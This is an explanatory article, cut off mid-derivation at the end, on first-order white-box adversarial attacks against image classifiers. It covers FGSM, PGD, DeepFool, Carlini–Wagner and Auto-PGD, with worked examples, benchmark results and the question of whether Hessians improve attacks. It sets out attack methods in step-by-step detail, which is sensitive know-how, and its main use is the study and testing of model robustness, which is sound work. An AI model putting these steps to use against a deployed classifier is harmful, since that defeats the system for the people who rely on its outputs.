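# First-order white-box attacks on neural networks, and whether gradients are enough

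## White-box access, input gradients and Hessians

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed, within a stated limit, so that a machine-learning model gives a wrong output. Typically, the input is a photograph, and shifting every pixel by an amount too small for a person to notice makes an image classifier assign the photograph to the wrong class. A white-box attack makes such inputs using knowledge of the model's architecture and weights. With that knowledge, an attacker can differentiate the model's error with respect to the pixels and so calculate which changes increase the error most. Nearly all published attacks use only the first derivative, the gradient, and researchers disagree about whether adding the second derivative, the Hessian, would improve them.

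*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), mentions work from 2004 that fooled spam filters built on linear classifiers. In 2013 two groups, one led by Christian Szegedy and the other by Battista Biggio, independently used gradient-based optimisation to produce adversarial examples against neural networks. Later attackers misled face-recognition systems with printed eyeglass frames and a road-sign classifier with black and white stickers. Most of the evidence on gradients and Hessians comes from image classifiers, partly because pixel values vary almost continuously, so calculus applies to them directly.

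### The attack as an optimisation problem

A classifier takes an input x (for an image, a long list of pixel values) and computes one score for each class, the class's logit. The class with the highest logit becomes the label. A function named softmax turns the logits z into probabilities that add up to one:

p_k = exp(z_k) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

The cross-entropy loss then measures how wrong the network is about an input whose correct class is y:

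L(x, y) = −log p_y

The loss is close to zero when the network gives the correct class nearly all the probability, and it grows without limit as that probability falls towards zero. Suppose a picture of a cat gets logits of 3 for cat, 2 for dog and 0 for ship. Softmax gives cat a probability of 0.71, and the loss is 0.35. If a small change to the picture moves the logits to 2.4, 2.6 and 0, the probability of cat drops to 0.43, the loss rises to 0.84, and the label becomes dog. The label changes when the margin, which is the correct class's logit minus the highest other logit, falls below zero. Here it falls from 1 to −0.2.

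An attacker who wants a wrong label can therefore look for the change δ that raises the loss the most:

maximise L(x+δ, y) over all δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

This is the untargeted form of the problem, in which any wrong label counts as success. An attacker who wants a particular wrong label can instead minimise the loss for that label. The perturbation budget, ε, is the largest change allowed.

The attacker cares about the label, and the loss is an imperfect proxy for it. With ten classes, a cross-entropy loss below 0.69 guarantees a correct label, because the correct class then has more than half the probability. A loss above 2.30 guarantees a wrong label, because the correct class then has less than a tenth and some other class must have more. Between those values, the label depends on how the other nine classes split the remaining probability. Attackers don't have to use cross-entropy, and some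 attacks reduce the margin directly.

An attacker's budget limits the size of the change, usually measured in one of two norms. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single value. The ℓ2 norm is the Euclidean length of the whole change, the square root of the sum of the squares. CIFAR-10, a standard dataset of colour photographs in ten classes, has images of 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values each, or 3,072 numbers per image. Image files store each number as an integer from 0 to 255, which software usually rescales to between 0 and 1. A common ℓ∞ budget on this dataset is 8/255, which lets the attacker change every number by up to 8 of the 255 steps, about 3% of the range. A common ℓ2 budget is 0.5, which lets the attacker change every number by about 2.3 steps, or a single number by half its range. The two budgets allow quite different changes, so a network's accuracy under one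 is a poor predictor of its accuracy under the other.

### What the attacker can see

Vassilev and colleagues classify attackers by what they know about the system. A white-box attacker has full knowledge of it, including its training data, architecture and hyperparameters (the settings its developers chose for training). A black-box attacker knows little or nothing about the model's internals and can at most submit inputs and read the outputs. A gray-box attacker falls in between and might, for example, know the architecture but not the weights. Among black-box attacks, score-based attacks use the model's confidence scores or logits, while decision-based attacks use only the final label.

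The NIST definition of white-box access includes knowledge of the training data, but the architecture and weights are enough to compute any derivative at any input. Work on gradient attacks generally uses the term to mean knowledge of the architecture and weights alone.

Full knowledge of the model is a strong assumption, which Vassilev and colleagues justify as a way to test a system against the worst-case adversary. Real fraudsters often succeed with much less knowledge. The NIST taxonomy describes a study of a commercial phishing-page detector in which researchers examined 4,600 samples that the detector had marked as uncertain and found 100 adversarial examples. The people behind those pages had cropped, masked or blurred images without using optimisation. White-box tests therefore measure how badly a model can fail, regardless of who is attacking it today. If a model's weights are public,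 every attacker has white-box access.

White-box access makes the gradient much easier to obtain. Ilyas, Engstrom and Mądry (2018), in *Prior Convictions*, studied an attacker who can only query the loss at chosen inputs. Such an attacker can estimate the gradient by changing one input value by a small amount h, dividing the change in loss by h, and repeating this for every other input value. For Inception v3, a classifier with 268,203 input values, this takes 268,204 queries for a single gradient. A white-box attacker can compute the gradient without this approximation error, using one forward and one backward pass through the network.

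An attack can often succeed with only a rough estimate of the gradient. Ilyas and colleagues ran a one-step attack on 1,000 images using a gradient in which a randomly chosen 20% of the entries had the correct sign and the rest had random signs, so about 60% of the signs were correct overall. The network still misclassified more than 60% of the images. They then built a gradient estimator that exploits the similarity between successive gradients during an attack and between neighbouring pixels. With a cap of 10,000 queries, it needed 1,117 queries on average for a successful ℓ∞ attack and failed on 4.6% of images.

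### What the loss, the gradient and the Hessian each tell an attacker

Optimisation theory classifies methods by the derivatives they use, which is separate from what the attacker knows. A zero-order method uses only the function's values, a first-order method also uses gradients, and a second-order method adds the Hessian. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) introduced this vocabulary to the subject with its "first-order adversary", an attacker who relies only on gradients of the loss with respect to the input.

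The input gradient g is the list of first derivatives ∂L/∂x_i, one for each input value. The input Hessian H is the square table of second derivatives, with ∂²L/∂x_i∂x_j in row i and column j. Where the loss is twice differentiable, Taylor's theorem combines them into an approximation that holds for small changes:

L(x+δ) ≈ L(x) + g·δ + ½ δᵀHδ

The term L(x) is the current loss, which indicates how close the network already is to an error but not in which direction to change the input.

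The term g·δ is the sum of g_i δ_i over all input values. The sign of g_i gives which way to move value i, and the magnitude of g_i gives how fast the loss changes as value i moves. Because each value contributes separately, an attacker who relies on this term alone can choose how to change each pixel without considering the others.

The last term describes how pixels interact. The entry H_ij records how the slope for value i changes when value j changes. Grosse's *Taylor Approximations*, a chapter of course notes from the University of Toronto, explains how to read the matrix along a direction v. The function curves upwards along v if vᵀHv is positive and downwards if it is negative. If it is zero, the behaviour depends on higher derivatives. When an attacker takes a step to increase the loss, the loss rises by more than the gradient predicts if the curvature is upward, and by less if it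 is downward. The Hessian matters most where the gradient is zero, because the gradient then gives no direction to move in. If the function curves upwards along some direction there, the attacker can increase the loss by moving that way. If it curves downwards along every direction, the attacker is at a local maximum.

A toy loss with two inputs shows what can go wrong with the gradient alone. Let the change in loss be exactly

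δ₁ + 0.2 δ₂ − 0.5 δ₁δ₂

with an ℓ∞ budget of ε. The gradient at the start is (1, 0.2), both entries positive, so it recommends raising both inputs as far as the budget allows. At ε = 0.1 this is right: raising both gains 0.115, while raising the first and lowering the second gains 0.085. At ε = 1 it is wrong. Raising both gains 0.7, and raising the first while lowering the second gains 1.3. The switch comes at ε = 0.4, where the interaction between the two inputs outweighs the small slope of the second. An attacker with the Hessian would see this from the starting point.

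But an attacker without the Hessian can reach the same answer by taking short steps and recomputing the gradient after each one. The slope for the second input is 0.2 − 0.5 δ₁, which turns negative once δ₁ passes 0.4. The attacker then starts lowering the second input, and at ε = 1 reaches the better corner with the full gain of 1.3. This works because the change in the gradient between two points gives information about curvature. For a small h, (g(x+hv) − g(x))/h is approximately Hv, the Hessian multiplied by the direction v. The toy problem shows that a single gradient can mislead, but leaves open whether a long series of them does. For a real network, whose loss has thousands of inputs and many local maxima, that question has to be answered by experiments.

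The boundary between first-order and second-order attacks needs a convention. A first-order attack uses only loss values and input gradients, while a second-order attack also uses the input Hessian, either exact or estimated. In their 2013 attack on deep networks, Szegedy's group used the optimiser L-BFGS, which estimates the Hessian from successive gradients and uses that estimate to choose its steps. Their attack was therefore second-order by this convention, even though it never computed a second derivative. Later work shifted towards first-order attacks, and by 2018 Ilyas and colleagues described most attack methods as first-order.

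Taylor's theorem has two limits that matter for attacks. First, it guarantees that the approximation error shrinks faster than ‖δ‖² as δ goes to zero, but it gives no bound on the error at a fixed budget such as 8/255. Second, it requires derivatives to exist. Many networks apply the rectified linear unit (ReLU), max(0, z), at each internal unit, and this function has a kink at zero, where its derivative is undefined. Grosse remarks that people in deep learning usually ignore such points and compute derivatives anyway. The resulting approximation is inaccurate at a kink, though in his experience of training networks this often does no harm.

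### Derivatives in the input and derivatives in the weights

The same loss depends on the input x and on the network's weights θ, and most of what textbooks say about gradients and Hessians in deep learning concerns the weights. Training holds the data fixed and adjusts θ to make the average loss small. An attack holds θ fixed and adjusts one input to make its loss large. Mądry and colleagues put the two in one formula, which describes training a network to withstand attack:

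minimise over θ the average of [ maximum over allowed δ of L(θ, x+δ, y) ]

The inner maximisation is the attack, and the outer minimisation is the training of the defended network.

Backpropagation computes both gradients. It runs the network forward on an input, stores the intermediate values, and then works back from the loss with the chain rule, multiplying by each layer's derivatives in turn. Continuing the backward pass through the first layer to the pixels gives the input gradient.

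The definitions carry over from weights to inputs, and so does Grosse's method for computing a Hessian-vector product Hv, which differentiates the gradient along a chosen v without forming H. Facts about the Hessian's structure carry over less easily. Grosse attributes the many zero eigenvalues of a typical weight Hessian (directions in which the loss has no curvature) to the network's surplus of parameters, which leaves some combinations of weights with no effect on the loss, but this explanation does not apply to pixels. The input Hessian is also much smaller. For a CIFAR-10 image it has 3,072 rows and columns, or about 9.4 million entries, whereas the weight Hessian of a network with ten million weights has 100 trillion. The fact that nobody can store the weight Hessian therefore does not settle what an attacker can do with the input Hessian.

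### Three views of the choice

White-box access permits both first-order and second-order attacks. An attacker who can differentiate the loss once can differentiate it again, except at kinks, so using gradients alone is a design choice.

One view is that an attacker loses almost nothing by using only gradients, because repeated gradient steps from several starting points already find perturbations about as damaging as any that a practical attacker could find. Others argue that an attacker can use curvature information from the Hessian to find adversarial examples, or smaller perturbations, that gradient steps miss. A third view is that the order of the derivative matters little, because attacks fail mainly when a model's gradients carry no useful signal or when the attacker has picked a poor loss to maximise.

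## How attacks built on the gradient work

The best way to turn the input gradient into a single change that fits the attacker's budget depends on the norm used to measure the change.

### The best step when the loss is linear

Suppose that the loss is exactly linear around the input, so that a change δ raises it by exactly g·δ. Under an ℓ∞ budget, each δ_i can take any value between −ε and ε, whatever the others do. Value i adds g_i δ_i to the total, which is largest when δ_i has size ε and the same sign as g_i, and then equals ε|g_i|. Adding these terms up gives the best step and the amount it gains:

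δ = ε·sign(g), with gain ε(|g₁| + … + |g_n|) = ε‖g‖₁

Under an ℓ2 budget the values compete, because a larger change to one pixel leaves less length for the rest. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, g·δ is at most ‖g‖₂‖δ‖₂, and it reaches that limit only when δ points along g. The attacker should therefore spend the whole length ε in the direction of the gradient:

δ = ε·g/‖g‖₂, with gain ε‖g‖₂

For a gradient g = (3, −4) and perturbation size ε = 0.1, the ℓ∞ step is (0.1, −0.1), which increases the loss by 0.7 to first order. The ℓ2 step is (0.06, −0.08), which increases it by 0.5.

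The norm that appears in the gain is the dual of the norm that limits the step. The dual of ℓ∞ is ℓ1, and ℓ2 is its own dual. Both steps follow a rule that Ilyas and colleagues give for any such budget, which is to move along the unit vector in the budget's norm that has the largest inner product with the gradient. This vector is the direction of steepest ascent, which depends on the norm. Under ℓ∞, only the signs of the gradient's entries affect it.

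The gain under ℓ∞ grows with the number of inputs. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) made this point about linear models. If the gradient has n entries with average size a, the gain is εna. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so at ε = 8/255 the gain is about 96a, and if a is 0.01, the predicted rise in the loss is nearly 1. Random noise of the same size does much less damage because its effects mostly cancel. If every value moves up or down by ε at random and the gradient's entries are equal in size, the typical change in the loss is smaller by a factor of √3072, or about 55.

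### One step: the fast gradient sign method

Goodfellow and colleagues applied the ℓ∞ step to the real loss of a network and named the attack the fast gradient sign method (FGSM):

x′ = x + ε·sign(∇ₓL(x, y))

FGSM needs only one gradient. Against logistic regression, a linear classifier with two classes, it is the strongest possible attack within its ℓ∞ budget. The classifier's score is linear in the input, and the loss always rises as the score for the correct class falls, so the step that lowers that score the most also raises the loss the most. Goodfellow and colleagues trained such a classifier to tell 3s from 7s in MNIST, a standard dataset of handwritten digits. Its error rate was 1.6% on the original images and 99% after FGSM with a budget of 0.25 on pixel values from 0 to 1.

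Deep networks are not linear, yet FGSM often fooled them too. At the same budget, it made a maxout network, whose units output the largest of several linear functions, misclassify 89.4% of the attacked MNIST images. Goodfellow and colleagues took this as evidence that networks behave almost linearly and that this near-linearity makes them vulnerable.

Later measurements count against the first half of that explanation. A ReLU network is exactly linear within each of many regions of the input space, and its gradient changes where those regions meet. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) examined the line from an image to its FGSM example and found that the two ends were in different linear regions. The line also passed through more regions than a line in a random direction. The gradient that FGSM computes at the original image therefore stops being correct before the step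 ends, but it is often still good enough to change the label.

A larger budget doesn't reliably make up for this. *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018), a survey, cites tests on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, in which the error rate under FGSM stayed around 63–69% as the budget rose from 2 to 32 of the 255 pixel steps. *DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) also reports that on some datasets FGSM failed on some of the images even with a very large ε.

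### Many steps: projected gradient descent

Alexey Kurakin and colleagues replaced FGSM's single step with several shorter ones and recomputed the gradient after each. Mądry and colleagues identified the result as a form of projected gradient descent (PGD), a standard method for optimisation under constraints. The attacker climbs the loss, which is the same as descending its negative. To project a point means to replace it with the nearest allowed point. With a random start, the attack runs as follows:

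1. Pick a random starting point within the budget around the original image x.
2. Compute the gradient g of the loss at the current point.
3. Add α·sign(g) to the current point under ℓ∞, or α·g/‖g‖₂ under ℓ2, where α is the step size.
4. Project the result back into the budget. Under ℓ∞, clip each value to between x_i − ε and x_i + ε. Under ℓ2, if the total change is longer than ε, shrink it to length ε.
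5. Clip each value to between 0 and 1, so that the result is still a valid image.
6. If the label has changed, stop. Otherwise go back to step 2, up to a fixed number of steps.
7. If every step fails, pick a new random start and repeat.

The clipping in step 5 cannot push the perturbation over the budget. The original pixel values lie between 0 and 1, so clipping to that range never moves a value further from its original.

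The attacker has to choose the step size and the number of steps. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) uses 20 steps of 0.25ε, which it describes as consistent with common practice. Together, these steps could cover 5ε, while the allowed range for each value is 2ε wide, so the attack can cross the range and still change direction.

Steps that are too short can make PGD weaker than FGSM. *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks* (2026) reports this on two cybersecurity datasets, where PGD was weakest at a step size of 0.01 and beat FGSM only at 0.05 and above. Ten steps of 0.01 can change a value by at most 0.1, which is only a third of a budget of 0.3. A model that withstands such an attack may be no more robust than one that fails under FGSM.

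### Why the starting point can decide the result

A classifier with two inputs and two ReLU units is enough to show what a random start can add. Let its margin be

m(x) = 1.3 − ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − 2·ReLU(x₂ − x₁ − 0.1)

With two classes, the cross-entropy loss rises exactly when the margin m falls, so the attacker moves the input against the gradient of m. The clean input is (0.2, 0.1), where the margin is 1.0. An ℓ∞ budget of 0.4 lets x₁ range from −0.2 to 0.6 and x₂ from −0.3 to 0.5.

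At the clean input, the first unit receives 0.3 and is on, while the second receives −0.2 and is off. The gradient of the margin is (−1, −1), so raising both inputs lowers the margin. FGSM moves in one step to (0.6, 0.5), a corner of the allowed square, where the margin is 0.2 and the label is still correct. PGD with a step size of 0.1 reaches the same corner in four steps, and the projection then keeps it there.

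| Start | Points visited by PGD | Margin at each point |
|---|---|---|
| Clean input | (0.2, 0.1), (0.3, 0.2), (0.4, 0.3), (0.5, 0.4), (0.6, 0.5) | 1.0, 0.8, 0.6, 0.4, 0.2 |
| Random start | (0.0, 0.3), (−0.1, 0.4), (−0.2, 0.5) | 0.6, 0.2, −0.2 |

At the random start (0.0, 0.3), the second unit's input is 0.2, so the unit is on. The gradient of the margin there is (1, −3), so the attacker lowers x₁ and raises x₂. PGD reaches (−0.2, 0.5) in two steps, where the margin is −0.2 and the label is wrong.

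The second unit has twice the weight of the first, but it outputs zero at the clean input and after any small change to it, so it adds nothing to the gradient there. PGD from the clean input raises x₁ and x₂ by equal amounts, which leaves x₂ − x₁ unchanged, so the second unit never switches on. Recomputing the gradient doesn't help, because it is the same at every point on the path. The random start worked because it was on the other side of the kink, where the second unit is on.

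If the attacker picks starts uniformly within the budget, 28% of them lie on that side, and PGD succeeds from all of these. With ten independent starts, the probability of at least one success is 96%. Another 16% of starts fall where both units are off, so the gradient is zero and PGD doesn't move. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) attributes PGD's advantage over FGSM to its repeated steps and random starts together. In this example, the repeated steps gained nothing without the random start. For real networks, Mądry and colleagues conjecture that other first-order attacks will not find much better maxima than PGD.

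### DeepFool: stepping to the nearest boundary

FGSM and PGD aim to increase the network's loss as much as possible while keeping the change to the input within a fixed budget. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes such attacks from minimum-norm attacks, which search for the smallest change that alters the label. A minimum-norm attack gives a result for every budget at once. If it finds a change of size 0.02 for an image, that image is vulnerable at any budget of 0.02 or more.

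DeepFool, the attack of Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, starts from a case that geometry solves exactly. Take a linear classifier with two classes that picks the label by the sign of f(x) = w·x + b. The boundary between the classes is the flat surface where f is zero. The shortest way there, in ℓ2, is straight along w:

r = −f(x)·w/‖w‖₂², with length |f(x)|/‖w‖₂

For a network, DeepFool treats f as linear around the current point, with the gradient of f in place of w. It steps to where this linear version reaches zero. The real f is usually not zero there, so DeepFool recomputes the gradient and steps again until the label changes. Because the steps often end on the boundary, the attack finally multiplies the total change by 1.02 to push the image across.

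With more than two classes, DeepFool compares the current label with every other class. For each one, it divides the size of the gap between the two logits by the ℓ2 norm of the gap's gradient, then steps towards the class with the smallest result. Under ℓ∞, it divides by the ℓ1 norm instead and steps along the sign of the gradient. The divisor is again the dual norm, which measures how much a perturbation of unit size can change the gap to first order. The larger this norm is, the smaller the perturbation needed to close a given gap.

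Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues note that, with two classes, DeepFool is a version of Newton's method for finding roots. This method needs only the first derivative of f, so DeepFool is a first-order attack, whereas Newton's method in optimisation uses the Hessian.

DeepFool is greedy and is not guaranteed to find the smallest change. In the two-input example, the ℓ∞ version starts from a margin of 1.0 and a gradient whose ℓ1 norm is 2, so it raises both inputs by 0.5, to (0.7, 0.6). The margin there is exactly zero, and the final push changes the label. But the margin is also zero at (−0.15, 0.45), which is only 0.35 away from the clean input. DeepFool overestimates the distance to the boundary by more than 40% because, like PGD started from the clean input, it never activates the second unit.

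Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues measured the average ℓ2 size of the change each attack made, relative to the ℓ2 size of the image. On a CIFAR-10 network called Network in Network, it was 0.023 for DeepFool, 0.024 for the earlier optimisation attack by Szegedy's group, and 0.12 for FGSM. DeepFool took 1.1 seconds per image and Szegedy's attack more than 50 seconds. The comparison with FGSM favours DeepFool for two reasons. They measured size in ℓ2, while FGSM is designed for ℓ∞. They also used one value of ε for FGSM across the whole dataset, large enough to fool the network on 90% of images, while DeepFool fits the size of the change to each image.

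### The Carlini–Wagner attack and the margin loss

Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, turned the search for the smallest change into a problem that a general-purpose optimiser can solve. The attacker picks a wrong label t and looks for the change δ that will

minimise ‖δ‖₂² + c·f(x+δ)

The function f is positive while some other class has a higher logit than t, and zero or less once t has the highest. The first term keeps the image close to the original, the second pushes it towards the label t, and the constant c sets the balance between them. Szegedy's group had used the same form with cross-entropy in place of f. Carlini and Wagner compared seven choices of f and built their attack on this one:

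f(x′) = max( highest logit among the other classes − logit of t, −κ )

Once t leads by κ, this function stops falling and its gradient becomes zero. Only the distance term then affects the image, pulling it back towards the original until the lead shrinks to κ. With κ = 0 the attack settles at the boundary, and a larger κ produces more confident errors. An attacker who will accept any wrong label can replace this function with the margin of the correct class, which gives the margin loss, or CW loss.

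The choice between logits and probabilities matters a good deal. Carlini and Wagner found that the logit of t rises almost linearly on the way from an image to its adversarial example. Softmax turns that line into an S-shaped curve that is nearly flat at the start, so an objective built on the probability of t needs a very large c to get the image moving. Once the curve steepens, the same c is far too large, and the optimiser moves quickly towards t without keeping the distance small. For one objective of this kind, the average c in their search was a million.

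In their tests on MNIST with randomly chosen target labels, the attack succeeded on 44% of images when they computed f from the softmax probabilities. It succeeded on all of them when they used the logits instead, with an average ℓ2 change of 3.47. The attack also succeeded on every image with cross-entropy, but the average change was 4.35, about a quarter larger.

To keep pixels in range, the attack replaces them with a new variable w:

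x + δ = ½(tanh(w) + 1)

Since tanh always lies between −1 and 1, every pixel lies between 0 and 1 whatever value w takes. This suits Adam, the optimiser that Carlini and Wagner used, which computes each step from running averages of past gradients. Clipping the pixels after a step would change the image in a way those averages don't account for. With the best objective, though, tanh made little difference in their tests. The average change to the image was 3.47 with tanh and 3.41 with clipping after each step.

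The attacker also has to find c. If c is too small, the distance term dominates and the label doesn't change. If c is too large, the attack succeeds but changes the image more than necessary. Carlini and Wagner therefore search for the smallest c that works. The version in *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* (2018), a software library, solves the minimisation for one c, records the result if it is the closest success so far, and updates c before the next round. In their comparison, Carlini and Wagner ran 20 rounds of 10,000 Adam steps, which takes 200,000 gradients per image, while a typical run of PGD takes 20. They used that many steps for completeness, although in 92% of cases Adam had come within about 5% of its final result after 1,000 steps.

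An attacker with a fixed budget can also use the margin loss, by running PGD on it instead of cross-entropy. Liu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *SDM*, give an example of what this can change, with two altered versions of one CIFAR-10 image, both within a budget of 8/255:

| | First version | Second version |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the correct class | 30.25% | 34.74% |
| Highest other probability | 20.24% | 57.45% |
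| Cross-entropy loss | 1.196 | 1.057 |
| Margin | 0.402 | −0.503 |
| Label | correct | wrong |

An attacker who maximises cross-entropy would prefer the first version, but that version fails because no single wrong class gains enough of the probability that the correct class loses. The margin ranks the two versions correctly.

Such cases are fairly rare. Liu and colleagues attacked a network that had been adversarially trained, meaning trained on adversarial examples computed against it. PGD with cross-entropy and a Carlini–Wagner attack restricted to the same budget both succeeded on 54.71% of the test images. PGD alone succeeded on a further 1.84%, and Carlini–Wagner alone on a further 1.57%. Running both attacks therefore finds more adversarial examples than running either one alone.

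### Auto-PGD: letting the attack set its own step size

PGD's results depend on a step size that the tester must choose in advance. Large steps cross the allowed set quickly but overshoot peaks in the loss, while small steps climb the nearest peak and may never leave it. In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) found that the loss under fixed-step PGD usually levels off after a few iterations, so adding more helps little. Their variant, Auto-PGD (APGD), starts with large steps and shortens them when progress stalls, so the user chooses only the number of iterations.

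Each iteration begins with an ordinary PGD step of size η from the current point xᵏ, followed by projection, which gives a proposed point z. APGD then combines the proposal with the previous move:

xᵏ⁺¹ = P( xᵏ + 0.75(z − xᵏ) + 0.25(xᵏ − xᵏ⁻¹) )

Here P is the projection onto the allowed set, and the last term inside it is the momentum. If the proposed move for a pixel matches the previous one in size and direction, the pixel moves the full distance. If the proposed move exactly reverses the previous one, the pixel moves back only half as far. Momentum thus damps the back-and-forth movement that large steps cause.

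The first step size is 2ε, the full width of the ℓ∞ range. A step this large takes every pixel with a nonzero gradient to one end of its range, so the early proposals jump between corners of the allowed set. Croce and Hein call this phase exploration and the later phase, which uses shorter steps, exploitation.

APGD decides whether to shorten its steps at fixed checkpoints. With 100 iterations these fall at iterations 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99, so the intervals between them shrink as the attack proceeds. At each checkpoint, APGD halves the step size if either of two conditions holds:

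- Fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the loss.
- The step size stayed the same at the last checkpoint, and the highest loss found so far hasn't improved since then.

The second condition detects cycles. If an attack repeats three small rises in loss and then one fall back to where it began, 75% of its steps raise the loss. This satisfies the first test, but the attack makes no overall progress. After halving the step size, APGD restarts from the point with the highest loss so far, because a more local search should begin at the best candidate.

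Croce and Hein compared APGD with six versions of PGD, with and without momentum and with three step sizes, on 43 models trained to resist ℓ∞ attacks. With cross-entropy as the loss, APGD beat the best of the six on 32 models. The single best PGD setting reduced average robust accuracy to 54.84%, and APGD reduced it to 54.00%. APGD's average gain over well-tuned PGD is under one percentage point, so its practical benefit is that it needs no tuning. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026), for example, still uses APGD as part of AutoAttack, an ensemble of attacks.

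### How much the refinements gain

Against undefended networks, most of the improvement in attacks comes from taking more than one step. Mahmood, Mahmood and Van Dijk (2021), in *On the Robustness of Vision Transformers to Adversarial Examples*, attacked several kinds of image classifier on CIFAR-10 with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.031, about 8/255. Each attack used 1,000 images that the network had classified correctly beforehand. The table gives the robust accuracy of four of the networks, which is the percentage of these images they still classified correctly under attack. ViT models are vision transformers, and the other two are convolutional networks.

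| Network | FGSM | PGD | Carlini–Wagner | APGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B-32 | 37.9 | 1.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| ViT-L-16 | 56.3 | 1.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| BiT-M-R101x3 | 85.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| ResNet-56 | 23.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

In tests by Mahmood and colleagues, BiT-M-R101x3 looks far more robust than ResNet-56 when judged by FGSM alone, but neither is robust to PGD. PGD already succeeds almost every time on these models, so more elaborate attacks can add little.

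The success rates of iterative attacks differ more on adversarially trained networks, but the ranking changes with the defence and the norm. Liu and colleagues tested a network trained with MART, a variant of adversarial training, on CIFAR-10. Under an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, the success rate was 48.47% for PGD, 49.37% for APGD and 53.70% for Carlini–Wagner. Under an ℓ2 budget of 1.0, Carlini–Wagner was the least successful at 48.60%, compared with 60.42% for PGD and 62.05% for APGD.

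Extra iterations help less than one might expect. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) cut APGD from 100 steps to 40, on the grounds that attacks that succeed usually do so early. Its reported accuracies are about 0.5% higher than those on the public RobustBench leaderboard. The shorter runs may not explain all of that difference, since the evaluation also used only a quarter of the test images and left out one of the usual attacks.

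Differences and errors in code can make comparisons between attacks unreliable. Cinà and colleagues tested 102 implementations of 20 attacks, giving each the same maximum number of forward and backward passes. They recorded the best adversarial example each attack found at any point, rather than the last one. Only a few attacks consistently beat the rest. Different implementations of the same attack produced significantly different results, and the team found five programming errors in the attack code.

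## The case that gradients are enough

Two arguments support the view that an attacker loses almost nothing by ignoring the Hessian. The first is that a network's loss is close to linear over the short distances within an attacker's budget, so the gradient gives the best change to the input almost exactly. The second doesn't assume near-linearity and relies on an experiment in which gradient steps from a huge number of starting points all ended at about the same loss. Near-linearity explains well why ordinary networks fail so easily, but the restart experiment matters more for networks trained to resist attack.

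### Many small changes add up

An 8-bit image file discards detail finer than 1/255 of the pixel range, so Goodfellow and colleagues considered it irrational for a classifier to change its output in response to smaller changes. A linear classifier with many inputs does so anyway, because small effects add up. If every weight has size 0.01, moving all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 along the signs of the weights shifts the score by about 0.96, whereas random signs typically shift it by about 0.017. A single gradient gives the attacker exactly the right signs, which random search would in practice never find.

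Goodfellow and colleagues expected deep networks to behave the same way, because designers build them from nearly linear parts. ReLU and maxout units are piecewise linear, which makes networks easier to train. Sigmoid units have an S-shaped curve, but people who train networks with them tune the units to stay mostly where the curve is almost straight.

If this is right, adversarial examples should fill broad regions, since any large enough change that has a positive inner product with the loss gradient should fool the network. To test this, Goodfellow and colleagues moved an image of a 4 along the sign of the gradient of a trained maxout network and recorded all ten logits. The logits changed in a visibly piecewise linear way, and the network kept misclassifying the image over a wide range of step sizes.

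Under the linear explanation, different networks should also make similar mistakes, because each resembles a linear classifier trained on the same data. The team tested adversarial examples made against the maxout network on a shallow softmax classifier, which is linear, and an RBF network, whose units respond only near stored centre points. On images that both the maxout network and the second model got wrong, the softmax classifier chose the same wrong label 84.6% of the time and the RBF network 54.3%. The gap fits the linear explanation, although the RBF network, the least linear of the three, still matched the maxout network's label more than half the time.

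Weights shrink as the number of inputs grows, as Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018) pointed out in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, so vulnerability grows more slowly than the proportional increase the arithmetic above suggests. Before training, software sets each unit's weights at random with a variance inversely proportional to the unit's number of inputs, which keeps signals at the same strength from layer to layer. With d inputs, a typical weight has size 1/√d, and the sizes of all d weights add up to √d. Doubling the height and width of an image therefore quadruples the number of inputs, halves the typical weight and doubles the shift.

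Simon-Gabriel and colleagues proved that this holds for deep ReLU networks with fully connected or convolutional layers. At initialisation, the ℓ1 norm of the input gradient, which sets the first-order gain of an ℓ∞ attack, grows as √d. The proof assumes:

- weights with mean zero and variance 2/(number of inputs to the unit),
- independent weights in different layers and uncorrelated weights within a unit,
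- ReLUs that block half of their inputs, regardless of the weights.

Standard initialisation satisfies the assumptions about the weights by design, and the assumption about ReLUs is a good approximation. The result doesn't depend on the network's depth or layout, because the variance of the weights exactly offsets the number of paths from a pixel to the output. The theorem doesn't cover residual networks, which add a layer's input to its output. Starting with much smaller weights would reduce the gradient, but in a deep network it would also weaken the signal until training became impossible.

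### One gradient step on a random network

A large gradient means the loss rises steeply at first, but it could level off before the label changes. A series of theorems rules this out for most networks with random weights. In each theorem, the network outputs a single number f(x), whose sign is the label, and the attacker succeeds by flipping the sign with a change whose ℓ2 norm is much smaller than that of x.

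Daniely and Schacham (2020) began the series with *Most ReLU Networks Suffer from ℓ² Adversarial Perturbations*. They considered random ReLU networks in which each layer is much narrower than the one before. They proved that, for most such networks and most inputs x, an adversarial example lies at most a constant multiple of ‖x‖/√d away from x, and that gradient descent with small enough steps finds it.

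Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues (2021), in *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks*, then showed that one step is enough. Their network is

f(x) = (1/√k) Σ a_ℓ ψ(w_ℓ·x)

where k is the number of hidden units and ψ is the activation function. Each a_ℓ is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The entries of each w_ℓ are independent Gaussian variables with variance 1/d, so w_ℓ has a length of about 1. The input x has length √d. For a smooth ψ, the argument runs as follows:

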